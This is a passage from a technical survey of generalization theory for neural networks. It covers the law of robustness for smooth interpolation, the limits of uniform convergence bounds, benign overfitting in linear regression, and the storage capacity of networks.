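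The same steps give a uniform convergence bound. For a class of $N$ functions with Lipschitz constant at most $K$, the largest gap is of order $K\sqrt{\log N/(nd)}$, plus a term of order $1/\sqrt n$. Smoothness thus improves the usual $\sqrt{\log N/n}$ term by a factor of $\sqrt d/K$.

### Storing an example in d + 1 bits

To show that the law is close to the best possible, Bubeck and Sellke place a smooth bump of height $y_i$ at each input $x_i$. The sum of the bumps has $n(d+1)$ parameters and a bounded Lipschitz constant. To use fewer parameters, they first project the inputs to $p/n$ dimensions, which raises the Lipschitz constant to order $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

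We can build a similar function from bits. Record only the signs of the coordinates of $x_i$, and let $s_i$ be the vector with these signs and entries of size $1/\sqrt d$. If $d$ is large compared with $\log n$, then $s_i\cdot x_i$ is close to 0.80, while $s_i\cdot x_j$ is close to 0 for every other input. Let $h$ be a ramp that rises from 0 at 0.5 to 1 at 0.7. Then

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,h(s_i\cdot x)$$

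fits every label exactly. Since the vectors $s_i$ are nearly perpendicular, at most about five of the ramps are active at any point of the sphere, so $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ there is at most about 13. The whole function takes $n(d+1)$ bits.

This shows why the law needs some limit on the weights. We can list all $2^{n(d+1)}$ functions of this form, clip them to $[-1,1]$, and let a single parameter $\theta$ move along the list, blending each function into the next. Moving $\theta$ by 1 changes the output by at most 2, so $J$ is at most 2. This one parameter can fit any typical sample smoothly, but it must range up to $2^{n(d+1)}$, so the logarithm in the law is of order $nd$ and cannot be dropped. Bubeck and Sellke describe a one-parameter family of this kind that lists approximations to all Lipschitz functions.

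That family is not a neural network, so they also construct a three-layer network. The signs of the coordinates divide the sphere into $2^d$ regions, which can be labelled in $2^{2^d}$ ways, and a single output parameter selects one labelling. They compute all the labellings with one activation by using the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem, under which any continuous function of several variables can be built from sums and functions of one variable. The activation is too complicated for them to write down. With up to $2^d/100$ random inputs, most inputs have a region to themselves, and some value of the parameter fits at least three quarters of the labels.

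At $d=40$ this covers 11 billion examples. Without its logarithm, the law would require a Lipschitz constant of order 660,000 for one parameter, but thin transition strips between the regions keep the actual constant below about 25,000. Bubeck and Sellke leave open whether ReLU networks allow a similar example.

### Where depth comes in

For a deep network, let $\Pi$ be the product of the operator norms of all layers, with norms below 1 counted as 1. For inputs of length at most 1, Bubeck and Sellke bound $J$ by $\Pi^2\sqrt p$ if every connection has its own weight. If we know only that no weight exceeds $B$, then $\Pi$ can be as large as $(B\sqrt p)^L$. So $\log J$ is of order $L\log(Bp)$, and the law weakens to order

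$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{pL}}$$

up to logarithms. If the product $\Pi$ is limited directly, $\log\Pi$ replaces the factor $L$. This is the amplification through depth that also dominates the metric entropy of networks with bounded weights.

For the running example with $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$, the choice makes a large difference:

| Assumption | Logarithm in the law | $\sqrt{nd/p}$ after dividing by its root |
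|---|---|---|
| Logarithm left out | – | 6.4 |
| Product of norms at most 10 | 27 | 1.2 |
| Every weight at most 1 | 184 | 0.5 |

The last row uses the earlier bound of about $10^{73}$ on $J$. "$d$ times as many parameters as examples" becomes 38 times with the middle row's logarithm and 6 times with the last row's. The constants weaken the law further. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version with explicit constants whose leading factor is $\varepsilon/512$, so none of these rows yields a useful guarantee for this network.

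Bubeck and Sellke did not know whether the factor $L$ is necessary. They pointed out that $\Pi$ is an upper bound on $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$, so any example that needs the factor must have $\Pi$ exponentially larger than $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$. They were not aware of such an example.

Digit extraction provides such an example if the network can share weights, which their theorem allows, counting each shared weight once. The weights store the $n(d+1)$ bits of the function above as base-3 digits, $t$ per weight, using only the digits 0 and 1. Each layer uses the same ramp to read one digit from every weight and then multiplies the remainder by 3, so these steps need only a few shared constants in total. A few more layers compute $f$. For instance, they can multiply a bit $b$ by a coordinate $x_j$ between $-1$ and 1 by computing $\max(0,x_j+2b-1)-b$.

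The network has about $nd/t$ parameters and about $t$ layers, so $pL$ is about $nd$. Multiplying by 3 in $t$ layers makes $\Pi$ at least $3^t$, but $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ is still at most about 13 because the digits do not depend on the input. At $t=100$, a network with about ten million parameters smoothly fits random labels on a million points in 1,024 dimensions. The factor $L$ is therefore necessary, up to a logarithm, for networks with shared weights.

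However, the construction uses about $nd$ units. It would need at least $nd$ parameters if every connection had its own weight, so it does not settle the question for ordinary fully connected networks.

*The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) studies a related question for networks without sharing, namely how many parameters a ReLU network needs to keep its output constant within a ball around every training input. Let $r$ be the radius as a fraction of half the smallest distance between inputs with different labels. Up to logarithms, $\sqrt n$ parameters are enough when $r\le1/(5n\sqrt d)$, as few as for fitting without the balls. At $r=\tfrac12$ with a million examples in 1,024 dimensions, the known lower and upper bounds are about 260,000 and 66 billion parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms. The output may jump between the balls, so these results do not limit $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$.

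### Two layers with arbitrary weights

The law began as a conjecture about networks with one hidden layer. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, conjectured that with $m$ hidden units, any Lipschitz activation and weights of any size, fitting random labels requires

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ge c\sqrt{n/m}.$$

Such a network has about $md$ parameters, so the conjecture is the general law without its logarithm and without a limit on the weights. About $n/d$ units can fit the labels, but if the conjecture holds, the Lipschitz constant must then be at least of order $\sqrt d$. With $n$ units a smooth fit is easy, because each unit can respond to a single input. For example, the function $\sum_i10\,y_i\max(0,x_i\cdot x-0.9)$ fits the labels with a Lipschitz constant of 10.

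An early proof for networks with small weights adds little. In *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, Husain and Balle (2021) show that, for inputs of length 1, $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ is at least about 0.007 divided by the Rademacher complexity of the class. This gives $\sqrt{n/m}$ with no logarithm when the weights are bounded. But a function that fits random labels, even only to the accuracy the theorem requires, correlates with random signs, so a class that can usually fit such labels has a complexity of at least about 0.37. The lower bound is then at most 0.02, which is weaker than the bound of order 1 that holds for any function that comes close to both $1$ and $-1$ on the unit sphere. Their bound for deeper networks has the same weakness.

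The first proof for arbitrary weights, apart from a logarithm, came in July 2026. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and inputs on the sphere with $d\ge3$, Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved that fitting $\varepsilon$ below the noise level forces

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ge c\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n}{(m+1)\log\big(C(m+1)nd/\varepsilon\big)}}$$

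with high probability. The theorem also covers other piecewise linear activations and Gaussian inputs.

A grid on unlimited weights would be infinite, so Shmalo covers the functions themselves. We can write any such network as a linear function plus terms $\alpha_j\max(0,u_j\cdot x-t_j)$, where each $u_j$ has length 1 and no two terms bend along the same hyperplane. Pick a point where only the $j$-th term bends and cross its hyperplane there at a right angle. The slope of $f$ changes by exactly $\alpha_j$. Both slopes lie between $-K$ and $K$ if $K=\mathrm{Lip}(f)$, so $|\alpha_j|\le2K$. (On the sphere the bound is $2K/\sqrt{1-t_j^2}$.)

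Huge weights that nearly cancel do not escape this argument. For example, $10^6\max(0,x)-10^6\max(0,x-10^{-6})$ never exceeds 1, but its slope between the two bends is a million. If two bends coincide exactly, we merge them into one term, and the large weights disappear. The remaining coefficients are bounded in terms of $K$, $m$ and $d$, and at resolution $\varepsilon$ the metric entropy is at most of order

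$$md\,\log\frac{md(2+K)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The rest of the proof follows Bubeck and Sellke.

The argument requires an activation with a kink. If the activation $\psi$ is smooth, the difference $(\psi(z+\eta)-\psi(z))/\eta$ can stay smooth while its two coefficients grow like $1/\eta$ as $\eta$ shrinks. The argument also fails when the inputs lie on a circle, because a line meets the circle in only two points and other kinks can cancel the bend at both.

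### The logarithm that is left

The sample size enters Shmalo's logarithm through $K$, because the lower bound can be as large as $\sqrt n$. He removes this dependence by comparing functions at a coarser resolution. Apart from a linear part, a clipped function with Lipschitz constant $K$ has a root-mean-square size of at most $K/\sqrt{2d}$ on the sphere. Starting the chain at this resolution largely cancels $K$ inside the logarithm, leaving $\log(Cmd)$ for a fixed $\varepsilon$. His proof requires $n$ to be at least of order $md^2\log(md)$.

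This improvement is of limited use. In high dimensions, the sharper theorem applies only to fits that beat the noise level by a very small margin. The VC dimension of these networks is of order $md\log(md)$, so the condition makes the sample about $d$ times larger than the VC dimension, and no network in the class can then correlate with random labels by more than order $1/\sqrt d$. An exact fit requires $md$ to be at least about $n/\log n$, and $\log(mnd)$ is then at most roughly twice $\log(md)$.

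It is not known whether any logarithm is necessary here. A natural way to prove one necessary is a packing argument. If the class contains $M$ functions at distance $u$ or more from each other, some of them must correlate with random signs by at least order $u\sqrt{\log M/n}$. Shmalo remarks that no packing at a single resolution can prove a logarithm necessary, since $u$ is at most of order $K/\sqrt d$ and $\log M$ is at most of order $md$ times a logarithm. These limits exclude a factor of $\log n$, but on their own they still allow a factor of $\log(md)$ at the coarsest resolution, so the remark needs more support than he gives it.

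The conjecture without a logarithm is trivial for widths proportional to $n$, because every fit has a Lipschitz constant of at least order 1. Shmalo also proves it for a single hidden unit with any Lipschitz activation, given enough examples. For widths from $n$ divided by a power of $\log n$ up to $n/4$, he reduces it to one unproven estimate. This estimate concerns the linear part of a smooth network together with the kinks whose thresholds $t_j$ lie below a certain cut-off. Their best combined correlation with random labels, averaged over the labels, must be at most $\varepsilon/4$.

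In numerical tests, the constructions he tried reached at most $\varepsilon/160$, but he has no proof. The estimate would settle only this range of widths. In November 2026 Peter still cited Shmalo's theorem, with its one logarithm, as the result on the conjecture.

The upper bounds are incomplete too. Shmalo builds a ReLU network of width $2n$ with a Lipschitz constant below 5, but no one has shown that narrower networks can reach $\sqrt{n/m}$ throughout the range. Shmalo also trained networks on 192 random labels in 24 dimensions while penalising steepness. As the width rose from 24 to 384, the measured Lipschitz constant fell only from 5.5 to 4.8, while $\sqrt{n/m}$ fell from 2.8 to 0.7. Training may have missed smoother solutions.

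### Other kinds of data

Real inputs do not fill a sphere evenly, but Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, prove a bound of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/p}$, up to logarithms, for any distribution on a bounded set. They present it as confirming the two-layer conjecture for weights of moderate size, but the conjecture counts hidden units rather than parameters, so their bound is weaker by a factor of $\sqrt d$. The bound is also at most a constant whenever a network can fit the data below the noise level, because such a fit requires $p$ times the logarithm to be at least of order $\varepsilon^2n$.

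The other bound, of order $\varepsilon n^{1/d}$, holds for every function, however many parameters it has, because many points in a low-dimensional space must lie close together. With a million examples, $n^{1/d}$ is about 4 in ten dimensions but only about 1.01 in 1,024 dimensions.

Peter relaxes isoperimetry to allow inputs with heavier tails, such as vectors whose coordinates follow a two-sided exponential distribution. The original rate still holds if $Q$, which is essentially $p$ times the logarithm, is at most $61n$. This excludes the case of most interest, in which $Q$ is about $nd$. For larger $Q$ the bound is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d\,n/Q$, which implies only that a smooth fit needs $Q$ to be at least of order $\varepsilon n\sqrt d$. Peter constructs a class that matches this weaker bound when $Q$ exceeds $2^{28}n$.

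For log-concave distributions, a broad family that includes this example, Peter's bound is weaker by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log d}$. This factor comes from the best published estimate of how tightly such distributions concentrate. Peter also states a bound without it that holds if the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture is true. Bizeul and coauthors announced a proof of that conjecture in a preprint in October 2026.

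For classifiers, *The Price of Robustness* (2026) combines the Lipschitz constant of the score behind each label with a measure of the average confidence of the predictions. A classifier that fits the data with far fewer than about $nd$ parameters must have either a score with a large Lipschitz constant or low average confidence.

Bubeck and Sellke also tried the law on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They replaced the pixel count of 784 with an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which puts $nd$ between one and ten million. In earlier experiments by Aleksander Madry and coauthors, networks trained to resist small changes to the images became accurate at between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative, and it leaves out the logarithm. If the logarithm contributed a factor of 20, the predicted range would fall to between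 50,000 and 500,000.

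## Overparameterised models that fit their training data exactly

The running example has 25 million parameters and a million training examples, so $\sqrt{p/n}$ is about 5 without any logarithmic factor. A factor of $\log p$ under the root would raise it to about 21, but both values are too large to be informative. Reducing $\sqrt{p/n}$ to 0.1 would take about 2.5 billion examples. A useful bound for such a network has to depend on something other than the number of parameters, and some researchers have argued that no uniform convergence bound can be small enough.

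### Random labels

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and coauthors showed that ordinary training can fit labels that have nothing to do with the images. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. An Inception network with about 1.65 million parameters still reached 100% training accuracy. Its test accuracy was 9.8%, no better than guessing. With the correct labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training set, and its test accuracy was 86% without regularisation and 89% with weight decay and randomly cropped images. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million images in a thousand classes, a larger network fitted 95% of random labels.

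The gap between training and test error was 14 percentage points in one case and 90 in the other, with the same architecture, inputs and training procedure. A bound that depends only on these three things must hold in both cases, so it must be at least 0.9.

This argument applies to a class fixed in advance. Bartlett and Long (2020) point out in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* that such a class includes functions that training would return only on very unlikely data. A smaller class, limited to the functions that training returns on typical samples from the actual data distribution, might still have a small gap.

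### A classifier with few errors and a gap near 1

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed a problem in which even the smallest such class fails. In the simplest version, each label $y$ is 1 or $-1$, and one input coordinate equals $2y/\sqrt n$. The other $d$ coordinates are independent Gaussian noise with variance $32/d$. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step per example, which adds $y_ix_i$ to the weights. The final weights are $w=\sum_iy_ix_i$, and the classifier predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$.

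Suppose $d=1{,}024\,n$, which for a thousand examples means about a million noise coordinates. The prediction is correct when the label times the output is positive:

| Input | Contribution of the signal | Contribution of the noise | Label times output |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | $0\pm1$ | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | $32\pm1$ | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | $-32\pm1$ | about $-28$ |

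The classifier labels every training example correctly and mislabels only about one new example in 30,000. But if we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example, it mislabels all of them. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so this reversed sample was as likely as the original.

In the most favourable use of uniform convergence, we may discard a fraction $\delta$ of all possible samples and keep only the functions that the algorithm learns from the rest. The gap must then be small for each of these functions on each remaining sample. If $\delta\le1/4$, then for at least half of all samples, both the sample and its reversed version remain. The function learned from such a sample has a true error near 0 but an error of 1 on the reversed sample, so the largest gap is near 1. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that for any $\varepsilon>0$, the true error is at most $\varepsilon$ and the largest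 gap is at least $1-\varepsilon$ if $d$ is large enough compared with $n\log(n/\delta)$ and $n\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

The norm-based margin bound for linear functions is also vacuous here. The learned weight vector has length $6\sqrt n$, inputs have length 5.7, and training margins are about 36, so the bound is about 2 at every sample size.

Nagarajan and Kolter also measured this effect in a trained ReLU network, though they did not prove it there. The inputs lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and each input's label was the sphere it lay on. A network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units learned this task from $n$ examples, with $n$ between 4,000 and 65,000, and its test error fell roughly like $1/\sqrt n$. They then moved every training point radially onto the other sphere and switched its label. The network mislabelled all of these points, even when there were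 about 60,000 of them. Since the points are uniform on the spheres, the moved sample again has the same distribution as the original.

### Bounds that grew with more data

They also measured how norm-based bounds change with the sample size $n$. They trained a five-layer network of width 1,024 on MNIST, one image at a time, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$. The distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, and the product of the layers' operator norms grew in proportion to $n$.

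Both quantities appear in the numerators of margin bounds. The bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and a similar one by Behnam Neyshabur and coauthors grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. Ten times as much data reduced the test error by a factor of 2.7 but raised the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8. A bound based on the parameter count would have fallen by a factor of 3.2.

Measuring distances from a centre other than the starting weights would not have helped, because the weights learned from two independent samples were also further apart for larger $n$. The bounds scaled better with $n$ when batches were larger, so the growth is not universal.

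### Which side of the gap fails

The function that makes uniform convergence fail in the linear example has almost no true error and has high error only on one particular sample. As Bartlett and Long observe, a guarantee of accuracy only has to rule out the opposite case, a function with low training error and high true error. In the example, every function in the smallest class has a true error of at most $\varepsilon$, so the one-sided gap $\mathrm{err}_D(h)-\mathrm{err}_S(h)$ is also at most $\varepsilon$.

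Nagarajan and Kolter state that their theorem does not cover one-sided bounds. They argue in defence that known proof methods give two-sided bounds. They show that this is true even of PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to randomised classifiers and are usually stated in one-sided form.

Switching to the one-sided gap does not by itself prove anything. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) note in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* that if an algorithm works, we can always choose the class of all functions with low true error. This class almost certainly contains the algorithm's output, and its one-sided gap is small by definition. But we can only know that it contains the output if we already know that the algorithm works.

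Surveys often describe the theorem too broadly. Leroux and colleagues write that Nagarajan and Kolter proved that every uniform bound over a fixed set of models is vacuous in deep learning, because such a set contains models that memorise noise. The theorem concerns two-sided bounds in specially constructed problems, and the function class it considers contains only functions that predict well. The survey defines the gap as one-sided, and that gap is tiny in the linear example. The theorem leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay or other explicit regularisation.

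In classical learning theory, uniform convergence is necessary for learning a class under every possible distribution, but *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* points out that it may still fail to explain why a particular algorithm succeeds on a particular distribution.

### Fitting noise without harm

The labels in these examples contain no noise. In 2019, Peter Bartlett, Philip Long, Gábor Lugosi and Alexander Tsigler showed when linear regression can fit noisy labels exactly while barely harming its predictions. They called this benign overfitting.

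Zhou and colleagues study a case simple enough to work through by hand, in which a few useful features determine the label, apart from noise of variance $\sigma^2$. A huge number of junk features each have a tiny variance, and these variances add up to $\lambda$. Suppose there are $n=10{,}000$ training examples, with $\lambda=100$ and $\sigma^2=1$. With enough junk features, the junk parts of the training examples are nearly perpendicular, and each has a squared length of about 100.

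The minimum-norm interpolator is the shortest weight vector that fits every label exactly, and gradient descent finds it when it starts from zero. Its weights on the junk features fit whatever the useful features leave unexplained. Each example $i$, with residual $r_i$, contributes $r_i/100$ times its junk part to these weights. The junk part of a new example is nearly perpendicular to all of these contributions, so they barely affect the prediction for that example. On the useful features, the weights are those of ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), which here shrinks them by about 1%. The true error is therefore close to $\sigma^2$, the best possible, although the training error is 0.

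A bound that explains this has to approach $\sigma^2$, and the usual choice of class fails badly. That class contains all weight vectors whose squared norm is at most the interpolator's, which is about $n\sigma^2/\lambda=100$. In some direction the sample variance of the features differs from the true variance by about $\sqrt{\lambda/n}=0.1$, and a weight vector of maximum norm in that direction multiplies the error by 100. The gap is then of order 10. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two-sided gap grows without limit if $\lambda/n$ tends to 0. They expect the same of the one-sided gap but do not prove it.

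They also adapt Nagarajan and Kolter's argument to show that no other choice of class works for the two-sided gap. Suppose there are no useful features, so the labels are pure noise. If we reverse the signs of all junk features and train on the modified examples, the learned function predicts $-y_i$ instead of $y_i$ on the original examples. Its squared error there is $4y_i^2$, or $4\sigma^2$ on average, while its true error is about $\sigma^2$. The gap is therefore at least $3\sigma^2$, three times what we need. This holds for many interpolating methods, including the one that minimises the sum of absolute weights. The theorem does not exclude a two-sided bound of, say, $5\sigma^2$, which would be correct up to a constant factor.

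### Only the functions that interpolate

Zhou and colleagues avoid both failures by applying uniform convergence only to functions with zero training error. This is standard when labels contain no noise, as in the classical bound for every function that fits the whole sample. The set of functions depends on the sample, and the one-sided and two-sided gaps are equal because every function in the set has zero training error.

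In the junk-feature problem, the worst interpolator whose norm is at most $\alpha$ times the minimum has a true error of exactly

$$\alpha^2\sigma^2$$

in the limit. Our numbers show why. Two interpolators can differ only in directions in which the training examples do not vary at all, and the true variance in these directions is at most about $\lambda/n=0.01$. With $\alpha=1.1$, the squared norm may rise from 100 to 121, which adds at most $21\times0.01=0.21$ to the error. An algorithm that finds only a nearly minimal norm is therefore safe as well, which an analysis of the exact minimum would not tell us.

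An extra logarithm or constant factor, even a factor of 2, would make this bound too large to show that the error approaches $\sigma^2$. An earlier theorem by Nathan Srebro, Karthik Sridharan and Ambuj Tewari implies a bound with the same leading expression, the squared norm of the weights times the squared length of an input, divided by $n$. In our example this is $100\times100/10{,}000=1$, exactly the noise level. But their upper bound on the factor multiplying this expression is $200{,}000\log^3n$, or about 500 million at a million examples. Removing $\log^3n$ would still leave a factor of 200,000.

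### Gaussian width

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended the result to linear regression with Gaussian features of any covariance and to any compact set $\mathcal K$ of weight vectors. They measure the set by its Gaussian width, which resembles Rademacher complexity with Gaussian numbers in place of random signs:

$$W(\mathcal K)=\mathbb E\,\sup_{w\in\mathcal K}|w\cdot H|,$$

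where $H$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. After rescaling the weights by the standard deviations of the features, every interpolator in the set has a true error of at most about $W^2/n$, with a leading factor that tends to 1.

For weight vectors of length at most $M$, the squared width is at most $M^2T$, where $T$ is the total variance of the features. Koehler and colleagues leave out a few high-variance directions, which they treat separately, and let $T$ be the total for the rest. They then show that some interpolator has a length of at most about $\|w^*\|+\sigma\sqrt{n/T}$, where $w^*$ is the true weight vector. Substituting this for $M$ bounds the true error of the minimum-norm interpolator by about

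$$\frac Tn\Big(\|w^*\|+\sigma\sqrt{\frac nT}\Big)^2=\Big(\sigma+\|w^*\|\sqrt{\frac Tn}\Big)^2.$$

This approaches $\sigma^2$ if $\|w^*\|^2T/n$ tends to 0, the high-variance directions are few compared with $n$, and the remaining variance is spread over many more than $n$ directions. These conditions are slightly more general than those of Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler, so uniform convergence can account for benign overfitting in this setting. The error term in the proof has a constant of up to 66. With that value, the theorem requires at least 20,000 examples for a failure probability of 1%, so it does not yet apply to our example.

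The same method works for the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute weights. Koehler and colleagues show that this interpolator's error can also approach the best possible in a junk-feature problem. They say this is the first such result for noisy labels and Gaussian features. In this norm, the junk counts as only about $\log d$ directions, so $\log d$ must be much larger than $n$. With 100 examples, that requires far more than $e^{100}$ features, or about $10^{43}$.

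Zitong Yang, Yu Bai and Song Mei made a similar comparison in 2021 for networks with one hidden layer whose hidden weights stay at their random starting values. They found a setting in which the gap over a norm ball diverges but the bound for interpolators in the same ball does not, so uniform convergence may still be useful there if it is restricted to interpolators. Koehler and colleagues point out that this result does not show that the error approaches the best possible. The norm limit in the analysis is a fixed factor $\alpha>1$ times the minimum norm of an interpolator, so they would expect a bound of about $\alpha^2\sigma^2$.

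All these results concern functions that are linear in the trained weights. Extending them to deep networks in which every layer is trained remains an open problem.

### Bounding a different function

Another reply gives up uniform convergence for the learned function $h$ and applies it to a substitute $q$. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, split the gap of $h$ into three parts:

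$$\big[\mathrm{err}_D(h)-\mathrm{err}_D(q)\big]+\big[\mathrm{err}_D(q)-\mathrm{err}_S(q)\big]+\big[\mathrm{err}_S(q)-\mathrm{err}_S(h)\big].$$

In linear regression, Negrea and colleagues choose $q$ to be the minimum-norm interpolator of the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. Nobody could compute this $q$ in practice, but a proof can use it. On the actual noisy labels, $q$ has a training error of about $\sigma^2$, so the last bracket is about $\sigma^2$. The middle bracket tends to 0 uniformly over all possible substitutes. The first bracket is the extra error caused by fitting the noise. Uniform convergence does not control it, so they use the direct calculation by Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler.

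They first claimed that this argument worked under weaker conditions than the original analysis. After Alexander Tsigler found an error, they adopted the original conditions, so the result reinterprets the earlier theorem more than it extends it. They also prove that if a class contains the learned function itself with probability above 2/3, the expected two-sided gap over that class stays above $1.5\,\sigma^2$ in the limit.

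Their second example is a classifier of bit strings that labels every training input correctly and makes a mistake only on a training input with every bit flipped. With 100 bits and a million examples, such mistakes are extremely rare. But the set of flipped inputs is as likely to be drawn as the original training set, and the classifier mislabels nearly all of it, so the uniform gap is again close to 1.

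To build the substitute, they redraw the first $k$ bits of every training input at random and average the resulting classifiers. The substitute then rarely errs on any particular flipped input. Their bound on the expected gap of the original classifier is 1.3% at $k=30$ but far above 100% at $k=20$. In general, discarding slightly more than $\log_2n+\tfrac12\log_2d$ bits per example is enough, where $2d$ is the length of the strings. The logarithm of the sample size is here part of the amount of information about each example that we must discard before uniform convergence works.

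### What the learned function cannot reveal

Bartlett and Long show that using another method of proof does not avoid these problems if the bound depends only on the learned function, the sample size $n$ and the failure probability. They consider bounds on the excess error (the true error minus the best possible) for minimum-norm linear regression. The bound must hold for every suitably scaled distribution without heavy tails, and must not become much worse when the sample size increases by up to a factor of two. For any such bound, there are regression problems with Gaussian inputs in which the excess error is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, but the bound exceeds a fixed constant with probability at least 1/2 for most sample sizes.

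The proof compares two sources of data. In the first, we draw $n$ examples with replacement from a fixed list of $n$ inputs, with fresh noise in the label each time. About 37% of the inputs on the list appear exactly once. For each of these, the interpolator returns the single noisy label from the training data. A new label has independent noise, so the expected squared error is $2\sigma^2$, twice the best possible. The excess error over the whole list is therefore at least $0.37\,\sigma^2$.

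In the second source, inputs come from a continuous Gaussian distribution and never repeat, so fitting the noise can be harmless. Bartlett and Long adjust the label noise and the sample size so that the learned function has the same distribution for both sources. A bound that depends only on this function has to be large for the first source, so it is also large for the second.

The training set shows which of the two sources it came from, since only the first produces repeated inputs. The training error also shows this, because no function can fit two different labels for the same input. The theorem therefore does not contradict the positive results for interpolators. Koehler and colleagues stress that the bounds it rules out cannot use the knowledge that the training error is small. Their own theorem also assumes Gaussian inputs, so it does not cover the fixed list.

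### No measure is tight everywhere

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, allow the bound to use the entire training set as well as the learned function. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every algorithm and every distribution. For a class of VC dimension $V$ and a sample of at most $V/2$ examples, they prove that any estimate of the true error from the training set and learned function must sometimes be wrong by at least 1/8, up to a term that vanishes as $V$ grows. This holds even if some function in the class labels all data correctly.

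The 1/8 comes from a case where the data lie on $V$ equally likely points that the class shatters, and at least half of these points are missing from the sample. The algorithm copies the labels it has seen and fills in the others from a fixed list. Its true error is 0 if the list is correct, and at least 1/4 if the list is wrong on half of the missing points. The sample and the learned function are the same in both cases, so any estimate of the true error is off by at least 1/8 in one of them.

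Under the theorem, estimates fail for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution. But most ways of labelling a shattered set have no pattern, so a bound that is loose for half of all combinations can still be tight for gradient descent on natural images. The result also depends on capacity rather than on the number of parameters. A single sine wave of unlimited frequency has infinite VC dimension, so the theorem applies to it at every sample size.

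A bound that also takes the algorithm into account can be more accurate, but only to a limited extent. For an algorithm that always returns the same function, the training error is an excellent estimate of the true error. Gastpar and colleagues prove a trade-off between how well an algorithm learns and how accurately its error can be estimated. One of their examples uses parity functions, which indicate whether a chosen subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. If an algorithm learns a suitable set of these functions from too few examples to learn all of them, no estimate can be within 1/4 of its true error for every parity function. For a similar problem with 11 labels, the figure is 0.45.

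Tight bounds therefore need assumptions about both the algorithm and the distribution. The theorem does not apply to estimates from a held-out test set, because the algorithm has not used that data. Gastpar and colleagues argue that their theorem covers most published norm-based and margin bounds when these are applied to large networks, but they acknowledge that other researchers disagree about which bounds it covers.

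### The debate in 2026

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, write that it is still unclear whether uniform convergence applies to practical networks. (Danica Sutherland also coauthored both papers on uniform convergence over interpolators.) They add that a small generalisation gap would answer only half the question, because it does not explain why a network can fit a new problem well with a function from a small class.

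Some recent work does not use uniform convergence. *Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks* (Bapu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bounds the test error of networks with zero training error by how closely the training data surround the test data. When the training sample is no larger than the input dimension, the paper constructs a ReLU network for which the bound depends on neither width nor depth. This independence is not surprising, because the network's first layer performs a minimum-norm linear fit and the later layers only pass the result on. The condition on sample size would limit the running example to 1,024 training examples. Evaluating the bound also requires the test labels, so it cannot be used to predict the error in advance.

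Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, aim to explain benign overfitting in networks whose layers all learn. They track the network's outputs on the training set during training and identify combinations of these outputs in which training does not reduce the loss. Label noise in these combinations cannot affect any test prediction. But under squared loss, the network also never fits this noise, so this result alone cannot explain why fitting every label exactly does no harm. For noise that the network does fit, they argue that random fluctuations between batches accumulate more slowly than signal. This argument requires an additional assumption about the stability of the gradients.

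## How many random labels a network can store

The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that a network can label in every possible way. The storage capacity is defined for random inputs with random labels, as the largest number of examples per weight that a network can usually fit with some setting of its weights. It is 2 for a single threshold unit. With a hidden layer of threshold units, the predicted capacity grows as the square root of the logarithm of the width. With a hidden layer of ReLUs, the predicted capacity levels off at about 2.65 as the width grows. In measurements on language models, the capacity per weight does not grow in proportion to depth.

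### Two labels per weight

Take a threshold unit with $p$ weights and its threshold fixed at zero, and give it $n$ random inputs with coin-flip labels. By a theorem of Thomas Cover, which *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) restates, some setting of the weights fits all the labels with probability

$$2^{1-n}\sum_{k=0}^{p-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

This is also the probability of at most $p-1$ heads in $n-1$ fair coin flips. It is 1 up to $n=p$, the VC dimension of the unit, and exactly 1/2 at $n=2p$. For 1,024 weights, it falls from 99% at 1.9 examples per weight to 1.4% at 2.1.

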